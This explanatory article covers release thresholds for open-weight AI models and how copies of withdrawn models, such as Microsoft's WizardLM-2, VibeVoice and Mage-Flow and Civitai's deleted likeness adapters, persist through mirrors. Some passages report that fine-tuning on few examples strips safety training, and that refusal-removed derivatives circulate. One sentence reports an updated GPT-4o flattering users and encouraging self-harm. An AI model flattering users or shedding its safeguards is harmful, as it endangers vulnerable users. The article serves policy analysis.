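# Release thresholds for open-weight AI models, and what happens to copies after a model is withdrawn

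## What an open-weight release is, and what a threshold or a withdrawal can do

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's help or knowledge. Llama, from the American company Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are well-known examples. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, where users can send it requests and receive answers over the internet but can't download the weights.

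Developers and governments have begun to set release thresholds, which are levels of computing power or capability at which the conditions for releasing a model change. They do so because a provider can withdraw an open model from its official channels but cannot recover the copies other people have made. Withdrawals, takedowns, laws and release tests between 2024 and 2026 offer some evidence on which thresholds slow the spread of dangerous models, what cooperation helps after copies have spread, and how much these measures hinder harmless open releases.

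People often call these releases "open source", but that term properly covers more than the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred independent experts, most developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the weights are the part that matters for risk, because having them lets a person adapt the model to a new purpose.

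### What the provider gives up

Someone who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the largest version of Llama 3.1, even in a compressed form, needs at least eight high-end processors, which cost about $200,000 in total. A small model derived from DeepSeek R1 runs on a personal computer. People without the hardware can rent it from a cloud company. Cost still keeps some users from running the biggest models, but the developer does not control that cost.

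A developer that hosts a model can filter requests and harmful answers, watch for misuse, limit how many requests each user sends, and block accounts. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the filters, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes as trivial, and the developer can't monitor or restrict their use. When a host fixes a flaw, every user gets the fix at once, but people with downloaded copies decide for themselves whether to install a new version. Many have good reasons to prefer a local copy, since it will behave the same way next year as it does today and sensitive data stays on site.

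A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to end access to it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

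Safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests, is one protection that stays with the model when its file is copied. But fine-tuning, meaning further training, on a modest set of examples can undo it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that needed as few as ten unrelated examples to defeat the best methods for making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge. Keeping dangerous material out of the original training data holds up better, though a user can still supply the missing information later.

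### The steps between closed and open

Providers have intermediate options, and much of the policy argument is about which one fits which model.

| Step | What the user gets | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited hosted access | Selected testers or partners send requests to the provider's servers | Choose each user, filter, monitor, change the model, shut it down |
| General hosted access | Anyone with an account sends requests, through an app or from their own software | Filter, monitor, update, block accounts, shut the model down |
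| Hosted fine-tuning | Users train their own version, which stays on the provider's servers | All of the above, and refuse suspicious training jobs |
| Gated download | Users receive the file after accepting terms or passing a check | Decide who downloads from the official page, and keep a record |
| Public download | Anyone takes the file | Delete the official page, or publish a newer version |

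Hosted fine-tuning is less safe than it looks, because users can train away a model's refusals there too, but the provider can still shut off the resulting model. Releasing the weights, the next level of access, is a larger change because the provider can't shut off copies that others have downloaded.

A download gate can control who gets a model's weights, but it has no technical effect once a user has the file. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open family of models, describes a gate on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that records each user's assent to an acceptable-use policy. That record has some legal value, because American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. A gate that admits only twenty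 vetted laboratories may well keep the weights from spreading, but if anybody can pass by ticking a box, the model is in effect public.

A developer can also move down the table over time, which is called staged release. The Chinese company Z.AI did this with its model GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, report that vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then gave more users hosted access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to the same report.

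### Three kinds of release threshold

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It misses anything that makes a model more capable without a large training run.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and an American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. These thresholds trigger duties for the developer but do not forbid publication. They are appealing because a developer can calculate training compute early, without judging how dangerous the model is. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, accepts them as a first screen but lists four ways around them: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more computation when the model answers. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take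 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts at each question. Fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, what takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two years, and at the fast end in less than seven months. A regulator would therefore have to move the threshold, but the range is too wide to say how often.

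A capability threshold depends on tests of a model's dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a network, so it misses any abilities that the testers fail to draw out.

OpenAI's "High" level covers "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", as quoted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Companies usually attach such levels to if-then commitments: if a model reaches the level, the company must add certain protections or hold the model back. The weak point is that a model can pass the tests and still be dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

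Tse and colleagues want the threshold set lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and want developers to test what a well-funded adversary could get out of the model after retraining it. They reason that a public release reaches every kind of user at once, and that these users help each other. Once a skilled team has removed the model's refusals and uploaded the result, a person with no skill can download it.

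A relative threshold compares a model with those already available, so it can allow the release of a hazardous model that is no more hazardous than they are.

Tse and colleagues propose the heaviest testing, with outside audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and light tests for those that fall well below. The best closed models improve quickly. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. A rule that applied only to open models above the closed frontier would have covered none of them.

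Relative thresholds are based on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. There is a strong case for this approach, because if anyone can already do something easily, withholding another model that does it protects nobody and deprives honest users. In its study, OpenAI gave these comparisons more weight than it had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing weights.

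Two difficulties remain. The first is choosing the baseline. A hosted model of equal ability is a poor comparison if its provider filters requests and bans abusers, because the open copy offers the same ability without that oversight. The second is that small increases add up. If each of ten releases raises some risk by 5% over the one before, none looks alarming next to its predecessor, but by the tenth the risk is 63% higher than at the start. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend, which seems right, though a developer reviewing only its own releases would miss most of it.

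### Four events that go by the name of removal

News that somebody has "removed" a model can refer to quite different things, and they reach different copies.

The provider may delete its own page, and then nobody can download the files from there. Deleting the page does not remove copies on users' machines, mirrors (copies hosted by others), or copies inside other companies' products.

A repository, a platform such as Hugging Face that distributes models other people upload, can take down an upload with or without the uploader's consent. This removes the copy at that address and any others that staff can find on the platform. Casper and colleagues note that platforms with so many models struggle to identify the ones that break their rules. Exact duplicates are easier to find because they share a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, but altering a copy changes its hash. A motivated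 person can also look for a copy elsewhere, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still counts takedowns as a significant barrier to many casual misusers.

Governments can also order restrictions on a model. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. Article 3 defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting a product back, taking it out of service or disabling it. (Both definitions concern AI systems, the products built around models, while Article 93 concerns models themselves.) The provider of a hosted model can do either by switching it off. The publisher of an open-weight model can stop distributing it but cannot disable copies that others have downloaded. A government could send further orders to repositories and companies on its territory, but these would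 mostly not reach private copies or foreign hosts.

Changing a model's licence does not delete existing copies. The new terms apply to people who download from the provider afterwards, while those who took the model earlier generally keep the rights they received. These rights are often broad. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive licences, which place few or no limits on use and redistribution. Restrictive licences are hard to enforce because developers can rarely see who is breaking them. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

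### Diversion: a model that is online for six hours

In export-control law, diversion means that goods reach a buyer or country the seller had no permission to supply. For AI models, it means that a withdrawn or restricted model reaches users through copies its provider does not control. This can be legal, because a permissive licence allows users to pass on the file.

In a hypothetical case, a company publishes a model at nine in the morning, finds a problem, and deletes the page at three in the afternoon. In those six hours, 200 people download the files, and three of them each upload the files to a different site. Deleting the company's page leaves 200 private copies and three public mirrors in place. If each mirror serves only 20 people a day, another 600 people will have the model after ten days, three times as many as got it from the company.

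Deleting the page did make the model harder to find and use. Old links fail, and a search for the model's name no longer leads to an obvious download. The company offers no documentation, corrections or help. Newcomers have to trust a stranger's upload and may have no way to check whether someone has tampered with it. Plenty of people will give up, including most of the idly curious. But every existing copy runs as well as it did at noon, and any of the 200 holders can put up a new mirror when an old one disappears.

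The speed of a withdrawal strongly affects whether copies remain available. Three re-uploads from 200 downloads is a rate of 1.5%. If each downloader independently has that chance of re-uploading, stopping after 20 downloads leaves about a 26% chance that a mirror exists, compared with about 95% after 200. A popular model passes 200 downloads quickly, so in practice a provider can rely on early withdrawal only when few people had access to begin with.

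### Deciding before the evidence exists

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. A developer that hosts its model can see how people use it and respond. An open release also produces evidence, often of better quality because outside researchers can examine the weights directly, but that evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release. If the developer then concludes that the model is too dangerous, it has to rely on action by repositories, hosting companies, and the people defending whatever is under attack.

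Özcan and colleagues conclude that waiting for clear proof of harm before acting could be a serious mistake. Delaying a release also harms researchers who cannot afford to train large models, speakers of languages that commercial providers neglect, and users who must keep their data on their own premises. But a developer can end a delay at any time and cannot undo a release, which is a good argument for caution where the possible harm is severe. The argument is weak for a small model with no dangerous ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for such models.

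A hosted trial only partly narrows the gap. Its users cannot freely alter the weights, so it reveals little about misuse that begins with removing the safeguards. The developer has to estimate that misuse by attacking its own model before release. The estimate does not bind anyone else. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

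## Microsoft's withdrawn models and the copies that remained

In April 2024, Microsoft released the language model WizardLM-2, which it should have held back under its own rules, and deleted it within hours. It later withdrew two more open-weight models, the speech model VibeVoice and the image model Mage-Flow. People outside the company kept and shared copies of all three, although the official files had been online for very different lengths of time.

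| Model | Official files online | Reason Microsoft gave | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 (text) | A few hours, 15–16 April 2024 | The team had missed a required toxicity test | Apache 2.0 |
| VibeVoice-TTS (speech) | About 11 days, 25 August to 5 September 2025 | People were using it in ways Microsoft had not intended | MIT |
| Mage-Flow (images) | About a week, from 22 July 2026 | None | MIT |

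### WizardLM-2

Microsoft researchers in Beijing made the largest version of WizardLM-2 by further training Mixtral 8x22B, an open model that the French company Mistral had released a week earlier. Microsoft's policies require its Deployment Safety Board to approve a model before publication. The board tests whether the model will do harmful things, such as producing violent or disturbing content, according to an employee cited in a report by The Information, which Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) summarised.

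The researchers, posting as WizardLM, apologised for removing the files. They explained that they had not released a model for months and had missed the toxicity test because they did not know the new process. They promised to run the test and republish the model. Microsoft had a release threshold but apparently no technical barrier to stop a research team from uploading files before the board approved them. A company could prevent this by letting only the approving body publish under its name.

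Several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to public repositories, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, which credited the investigations firm Memetica with the discovery. A list of mirrors also soon circulated, Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reported. At least one re-upload was still public in July 2026, more than two years later.

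Commercial hosts, which run open models on their own servers and charge for access, also had copies. One of them, OctoAI, launched the model just before Microsoft withdrew it and kept it running. Another still listed its version, dated 16 April 2024, in 2026. OctoAI observed in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* that the withdrawal had increased interest, because people wanted the model they presumed was toxic.

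OctoAI then had the testing company Vijil run its own toxicity test. Vijil sent 9,900 provocative prompts to each model and used another model to judge the answers. Higher scores mean less toxic output, and WizardLM-2 scored 98.33, compared with 89.46 for the Mixtral model it was based on. Only 50 of the prompts were adversarial attacks, and OctoAI had an interest in a good result because it was selling access to WizardLM-2. OctoAI's figures also appear to contain an error. It reports an overall score of 92.93 for another chat model, the older Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, but that model's category scores average 98.5, which would put it about level with WizardLM-2.

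Even so, the gap between WizardLM-2 and its base model, Mixtral 8x22B, is large. Anyone who wanted toxic text could already get more of it from the base model, so the WizardLM-2 mirrors probably added little risk on this measure. The test did not cover dangerous abilities such as hacking. Nobody outside Microsoft knew any of this when the copies began to spread.

### VibeVoice

VibeVoice-TTS turns text into as much as 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. Microsoft wrote on 5 September, in the project log of *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had removed the code because it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft did not describe those uses, but its warnings about the model mention impersonation, fraud and disinformation. In an earlier version of the statement, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had disabled the repository until it was confident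 about misuse, which suggests that it first meant the removal to be temporary.

Microsoft took down the code and the larger version of the model, but it was still offering the weights of a smaller version in July 2026, when its *VibeVoice* collection page showed about 35,000 downloads for that version. In December 2025 the company also released a new real-time speech model that, unlike copies of the earlier model, restricts which voices people can use. Microsoft supplied the voices in a built-in format, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team.

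Users had posted a backup of the code by 4 September, the day before Microsoft's statement, and people were still sharing the larger model's files in 2026. All information about these copies comes from the people who keep them. The backup matters more than it would after a full withdrawal because people can use it with weights that Microsoft still distributes.

### Mage-Flow

Mage-Flow generates and edits images. It has 4 billion parameters, which is small for its field, and runs on a single high-end graphics card. The technical paper, *Mage-Flow* (2026), calls it a "research-friendly foundation". Microsoft published six versions on Hugging Face on 22 July 2026.

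The page for one version, Microsoft's *Mage-Flow-Base*, was still up on 28 July. A day later an automated news digest, Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, reported that the official pages returned errors and users were sharing mirrors. The digest is a weak source, but at least one person who re-uploaded the model also describes the removal. Microsoft gave no public reason. It could have found a safety problem, a legal problem with the training data, or a mistake in the files, and people with copies would need to respond differently to each.

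### How copies outlast the official page

The files of Mage-Flow-Base totaled 17.5 gigabytes, which takes about 23 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. Many people also keep copies without deciding to, because when a program loads a model from Hugging Face by name, the software usually saves the files on the user's disk for reuse. When several of Meta's models temporarily disappeared from the site, a user reported in the forum thread *Page 404 for … facebook/bart-large-mnli* that old code failed with an error when connected to the internet but still worked offline, probably because it used the saved files.

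Some holders then upload their copies as they are, while others first convert them for different software. By the time Microsoft removed Mage-Flow, third parties had published it in GGUF (a format for running models on ordinary computers), MLX (for Apple's chips) and FP8 (which stores each weight in 8 bits). Daily News reported that these versions stayed available. A search of a repository for files with the same hashes as Microsoft's would not find any of them.

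Software developers also make copies as part of their normal work. ComfyUI is a widely used image-generation program, and its developers added support for Mage-Flow soon after the release, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow*. They repackaged the files for their users in Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*, a 58.8-gigabyte collection that went up around 25 July, several days before the removal. In late August the program's documentation, ComfyUI's *Mage-Flow*, still explained how to use the model and linked to that collection. This copy may well outlast one that an individual posts in protest, because an organisation maintains it and people find it through software they already use.

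Other tools depend on the official address. Soon after the release, Apolinario of Hugging Face offered Microsoft a public demonstration that Hugging Face's open-source team had built on Mage-Flow-Base (*Demo for this model on Spaces*). Such a tool can stop working when the official files disappear, unless it has stored them or someone points it to another copy.

A mirror can have the same problem. *Mage-Flow*, uploaded by OsGo, reproduces Microsoft's description with the sample code unchanged. The code still tries to download the model from Microsoft's deleted page, so a newcomer who follows it will get an error. OsGo's page showed seven downloads in a month.

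### What a careful copy records

Another Hugging Face user, M-vdBerg, documented a mirror more carefully. The page, *Mage-Flow*, opens with a statement that the model is not the uploader's own and that Microsoft has not endorsed the mirror. M-vdBerg identifies which of the six versions the mirror holds, credits the original team and keeps Microsoft's description in a separate file. The sample code points to the mirror.

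M-vdBerg describes the files as identical to the ones downloaded from Microsoft and lists their hashes. If a user's file matches the listed hash, it has not changed since M-vdBerg made the list, but it may still differ from Microsoft's original. To check this, a user needs a hash recorded from the official page before it disappeared, or at least a matching copy from someone who downloaded the model independently.

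The source revision would help here, because Hugging Face gives each change to a repository a code that identifies exactly which state of the files somebody copied. M-vdBerg left the template's placeholder text in the field for it. The date of copying is also doubtful. M-vdBerg says the copy was made on or around 30 July, before the removal, but Daily News had reported the removal by 29 July. M-vdBerg probably wrote down the date from memory and was a day or two out. Anyone copying a model can avoid both gaps by saving the revision code and the date with the files.

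M-vdBerg also repeats Microsoft's limits on use. The model is for research only, not for products or services, and a person should supervise its use. M-vdBerg warns on the page that re-hosting adds no safety review or support, and offers to take the mirror down if a rights holder asks.

### Why a permissive licence leaves little room for takedowns

Microsoft might have trouble insisting on that offer. The MIT licence lets anyone who obtains a copy use, change and redistribute it, even commercially, provided they keep the copyright and licence notice. A copyright takedown requires a claim that someone copied a work without the owner's permission, and Microsoft had given everyone permission.

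The Apache 2.0 licence, which covered the two published sizes of WizardLM-2, expressly makes its copyright permission perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence has no such wording, so a company that used it could try to argue that it may cancel the permission. The company would have to persuade a court that the cancellation binds people who had already relied on the licence. It might first have to show that copyright protects model weights, which is unsettled.

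The "research only" limit does not obviously help Microsoft. In *Mage*, the code repository for the model family, Microsoft lists Mage-Flow under the MIT licence and puts the research limit in a separate note on responsible AI. ComfyUI Wiki told its readers that the model was free for commercial use, which the licence allows. M-vdBerg was probably stricter than the law requires in treating the limit as binding on the mirror.

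A provider can still object if a mirror uses its name to suggest an endorsement, ask a repository to remove files under the repository's own rules, or ask the people who posted the files to take them down. These options all depend on cooperation or on grounds other than copyright in the model.

The situation is different when someone else claims rights in the training data, because even a permissive licence from the model's developer cannot grant those rights. Edwin Rijgersberg, a machine-learning engineer, made the Dutch language model GEITje-7B as a hobby by training the open model Mistral 7B on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Dutch text. In January 2025 he deleted the weights after a demand from BREIN, a Dutch foundation that enforces copyright. BREIN objected that the training data included tens of thousands of books from Library Genesis, an illegal online library, as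 well as texts copied from news sites.

Rijgersberg argued that European law allows researchers to mine texts for scientific purposes. BREIN answered that the exception requires lawful access to the texts, and that he had offered the model for commercial use. No court decided the matter, because Rijgersberg could not afford a long case, according to TorrentFreak's *LLM Taken Down Following Legal Pressure from Anti-Piracy Group* (2025). A week after GEITje was taken down, a second Dutch developer took down a model without further discussion. BREIN wrote that the alternative was a lawsuit. These removals show that a credible threat to sue can get an individual developer to withdraw a model quickly, but they do not establish that the models were illegal.

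The demand also did not remove everything made from GEITje. On his page for the chat version, *GEITje-7B-chat*, Rijgersberg announces that he has deleted all the weights, but Hugging Face still lists five compressed versions and six applications that use the model there. In 2026, OSAI Index's public catalogue entry, *Geitje*, still listed another developer's derivative, GEITje-7B-ultra, with its download page. Someone had also modified that derivative to remove its refusals. Featherless AI's *GEITje-7b-ultra-Heretic* (2026) dates the modified model to 21 February 2026, thirteen months after Rijgersberg deleted the original.

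### When a mirror does good

Researchers have a strong reason to want old models to stay available, since they cannot repeat an experiment on a model that no longer exists. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. For 41.6% of them, the model's actual or scheduled retirement date was within two years of the paper's publication. For 256 mentions, the provider had retired the model before the paper appeared.

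The loss can come much sooner. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audited their own study of fifteen models, for which they had taken measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When they checked again on 17 August, ten of the models had disappeared from the service they had used. They concluded that nobody can now run the study as designed.

Most of the models in the biomedical count were hosted, so their users had no copies to keep using. Open weights solve this problem only if somebody keeps a copy. A student who began a project with Mage-Flow on 23 July needed a private copy or a mirror to finish it a week later. A developer who had built the model into a program needed one too. If Microsoft removed the model for a reason unrelated to safety, the mirrors were useful and did almost no harm.

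The same arrangements defeat a withdrawal made for good reasons. The people who run VibeVoice mirrors get a working speech model, while a faked voice harms the person it imitates and whoever believes it. Reproducibility is a weaker defence here, because a provider could meet most of the scientific need by keeping the files and giving them to researchers it has vetted. This would not keep ordinary users' software running, but that seems an acceptable loss for a model that can impersonate people.

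Because Microsoft hasn't explained why it withdrew Mage-Flow, M-vdBerg, Comfy-Org and Hugging Face can't tell whether they are preserving a harmless research tool or spreading something dangerous. A provider that withdraws a model should at least state whether the reason is safety, law or a technical fault, and whether it wants others to delete their copies. A warning could also attract people who want the dangerous version, as OctoAI saw with WizardLM-2, but that rush followed a vague mention of toxicity. Vagueness therefore offers little protection, and a provider can name the kind of problem without explaining how to exploit it. M-vdBerg's offer suggests that at least some holders would comply with a request to delete.

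### What nobody has counted

Nobody knows how many private copies of these models exist. A repository's download figures are a poor guide, because one person may download a model many times and a company may download it once for thousands of users. Hugging Face does not track downloads of M-vdBerg's mirror. 404 Media wrote that WizardLM-2 had "spread far and wide", but its evidence was that several people had re-uploaded the model, which is weak evidence of how many others use it.

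There is little research on deleted models. The closest measurement comes from *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), a study of how developers name and update their models. During the study, 95 of the 52,227 repositories (about 0.2%) became inaccessible, though some owners may only have renamed theirs. The researchers did not investigate why the repositories became inaccessible or whether copies survived elsewhere.

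Those who enforce removals are not much better informed. In August 2024, after BREIN had taken down the Dutch dataset later linked to GEITje, its director could not say how far the data had spread, according to Sterling's (2024) Reuters report, *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset*. Public copies are easier to trace if someone saves the hashes before the originals disappear. Two Zurich researchers have a list of hashes for models that Civitai, an image-model site, deleted in 2025, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. No comparable list has appeared for Microsoft's three models.

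## Civitai's 2025 ban and the models re-uploaded to Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned user-uploaded models that imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. By July users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face.

Most likeness models are adapters, small add-on files that let a general image model draw a particular person. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages but allowed the adapters. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 33,804 likeness adapters on the site in January 2025, about 15% of all its adapters, and identified 8,243 of the people they imitated. Actors were the largest group, and adult performers were the second largest among women. Users had downloaded such models almost 15 million times and were adding nearly 2,400 a month by the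 end of 2024, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025).

### From the first warning to the re-uploads

Civitai sells memberships and credits for generating images, so it depends on firms that process card payments. 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers* reported that in April 2025, under pressure from these firms, Civitai stopped creators from earning money on likeness content and made that content harder to find. It still lost its card processor, and users would not be able to buy credits or start memberships by card from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

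The ban followed on 22 May. Civitai said in *Policy Update* (2025) that it had to remove models of real people's likenesses that week to continue talks with "specialist payment partners". It also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which the American president had just signed. The ban covered all images of real people, including innocuous ones such as fan art of Indiana Jones that showed Harrison Ford. Uploaders would keep access to their own files for "a short period of time".

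Civitai users had started organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, and they sped up after the announcement. 404 Media reported that by July the group had hundreds of members, who were still finding deleted models and re-uploading them to Hugging Face. They had also built a website where anyone could look up a deleted model and find its surviving copies.

The reporter who exposed them also used that website, looking up models from a list of deleted ones kept by the Zurich researchers Wagner and Cetinic. The total of 5,000, about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, is a minimum because this method could find only copies that the archivists had listed. Other copies surely existed elsewhere, but the ban probably did make many of the models harder to get. In May, 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* had predicted that the ban would significantly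 hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media. More than a week later the models were still up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. One model Transformer found was explicitly for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in its sample pictures. It had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so it predated Civitai's ban. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the models it had reviewed. By 24 July the company had removed only some of them and had not banned the most active uploaders. A spokeswoman said its team was always working to identify such content, and asked people to report what they found.

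### Who could see the copies, and who could act

| Party | What they could see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | The names, labels, hashes and uploaders of models on its own site | Delete its copies, and tell other platforms what it had deleted |
| Hugging Face | The files and accounts on its own site, often with no useful description | Compare files with a list of hashes, delete them, ban uploaders |
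| Payment firms | What their customers' sites offered | Refuse to process a site's payments |
| Journalists and researchers | Public pages, and data they had collected before the ban | Trace copies, publish findings, report addresses |
| People depicted | Copies they happened to find or hear about | Report each copy, or take legal action over images in some countries |

An actress depicted by one of the re-uploaded models would not have found it by searching Hugging Face for her name, because the uploaders had given the models uninformative names. Transformer noted that sharing nonconsensual sexual images was illegal in the United States and Britain, but that neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools for making them as of July 2025.

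Removing likeness adapters also does little to protect people who aren't famous. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan board where users request fake nudes, found that most of the targets were not celebrities. Training an adapter takes perhaps 20 clear photographs of its subject, which are easy to find for an actor. Newer general-purpose tools can work from one photograph, without an adapter for that person.

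Payment firms got the quickest results. After Civitai's ban, many of its users moved their models to a rival site, Tensor.Art, according to 404 Media (2025). 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that in July Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment firms, though it described the restrictions as temporary. This kind of pressure works on a site that sells things to the users concerned, but it is harder to apply to volunteers who give files away, or to Hugging Face, which lets people download models for free and earns money from other services. It is also crude, because a payment firm wants to avoid a category of business. Civitai therefore banned harmless portraits along with pornographic ones, and creators could not appeal to the firm that had demanded the ban.

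### Why the models moved

Civitai's users had plenty of warning. The company signalled in April 2025 that it wanted less of this content, but the files stayed public for another month. The May announcement seems to have limited access to the uploaders, which is a fair way to let people keep their own work. Rule changes at Civitai had prompted downloads before. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) records that when the company tightened its rules in 2023, one user wrote of spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared. A platform that expects to remove a class of models would do better to stop public downloads before explaining why.

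*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of 23,947 image models on eight sites, provides the clearest sign of this hoarding. All the models were advertised for uses that at least one major site restricts, mostly sexual content or copyright infringement, and only 935 imitated real people. Nearly half of the models dated to April 2025 appeared on a single archive site on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Bulk copying by archivists seems a more likely explanation than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the new rules may have led developers to choose another platform. Everything in their sample from that site is a copy from elsewhere, and the number of new models advertised for restricted uses on Civitai hardly fell (451 in April, 446 in May).

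At the time, Hugging Face relied heavily on users to report violations, but the re-uploads were hard to notice. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, the project pages where uploaders keep files. About 80% of the repositories had no description or an empty one. But only 424 accounts had uploaded the files, and a third of the repositories held more than a hundred files each. Hugging Face could therefore have reached most of these copies by reviewing a few hundred accounts, starting from the archive's public links.

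Nobody appears to have given Hugging Face a list of the models Civitai had removed, and neither company has described such an exchange. Checking for them would have been technically easy, because Civitai already identified each model by its hash and Hugging Face could have computed the same hashes for the files on its servers. This would probably have caught many of the re-uploaded models, since archivists want to preserve the originals unaltered. Neither company had built an index covering both platforms, though the volunteers had.

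Estimates of how many removed models survive depend on which models the researchers counted. Wang and colleagues found that 997 of the archive's 8,318 models (12%) were no longer on Civitai. *From Celebrities to Anyone* covered only sexual models that forum users were sharing. Of those shared through one archive, 63% were no longer on Civitai. The second figure is more worrying because people were using those models for abuse.

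Wang and colleagues also report that platforms had copied 40.76% of their models from other platforms, but that figure does not represent ordinary sites well because more than a third of the sample came from the archive. Without the archive, 1,442 of 15,629 models, or about 9%, were labelled as copies.

### A model is both content and a tool

The two platforms also had different rules. Gorwa and Veale, who study how platforms govern what users post, explain that good rules for models are hard to write because a model is both a tool and a kind of content. A moderator can look at a photograph and decide whether it breaks the rules, but most of what people will make with a model does not exist when the moderator has to decide. A model is still partly like a photograph, because it can reproduce material from its training data. GPT-J, an open language model, has memorised at least 1% of its training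 text. British law on child abuse images already covers data that someone can turn into such an image, which could include some models.

A platform could remove a model because of what its developer intended, what people have done with it, or what they could do with it. Intended use is the easiest to judge because developers usually describe it. To judge actual use, a platform has to follow events outside its own site or assess other people's evidence about them. Judging possible use takes testing and foresight, and almost any capable image model could produce something harmful.

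Civitai banned all models of real people because of how they could be used. This rule is simple to apply when models are labeled, but it also removes satire, fan art and models that people have made of themselves. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without consent or used to harass, so its rule depends on purpose and use. 404 Media pointed out that the policy did not explicitly forbid likeness models. Two of the re-uploaded models imitated Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to mock. Once an uploader removes a model's description, moderators can no longer tell from the page what the model is for.

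The difficulty of judging general tools explains only some of what Hugging Face left up. Most of the adapters that Transformer discussed were labeled in their file names or descriptions as intended for pornographic image generators. Hugging Face could have removed those under its existing policy without deciding how to treat general tools.

Searching for suspicious words is not a good substitute for judging a model's purpose. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched terms associated with abusive images. Some of the terms are ordinary words, so the total must include innocent models, and it would miss any re-upload with a meaningless name.

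### Xi Jinping and Joe Biden

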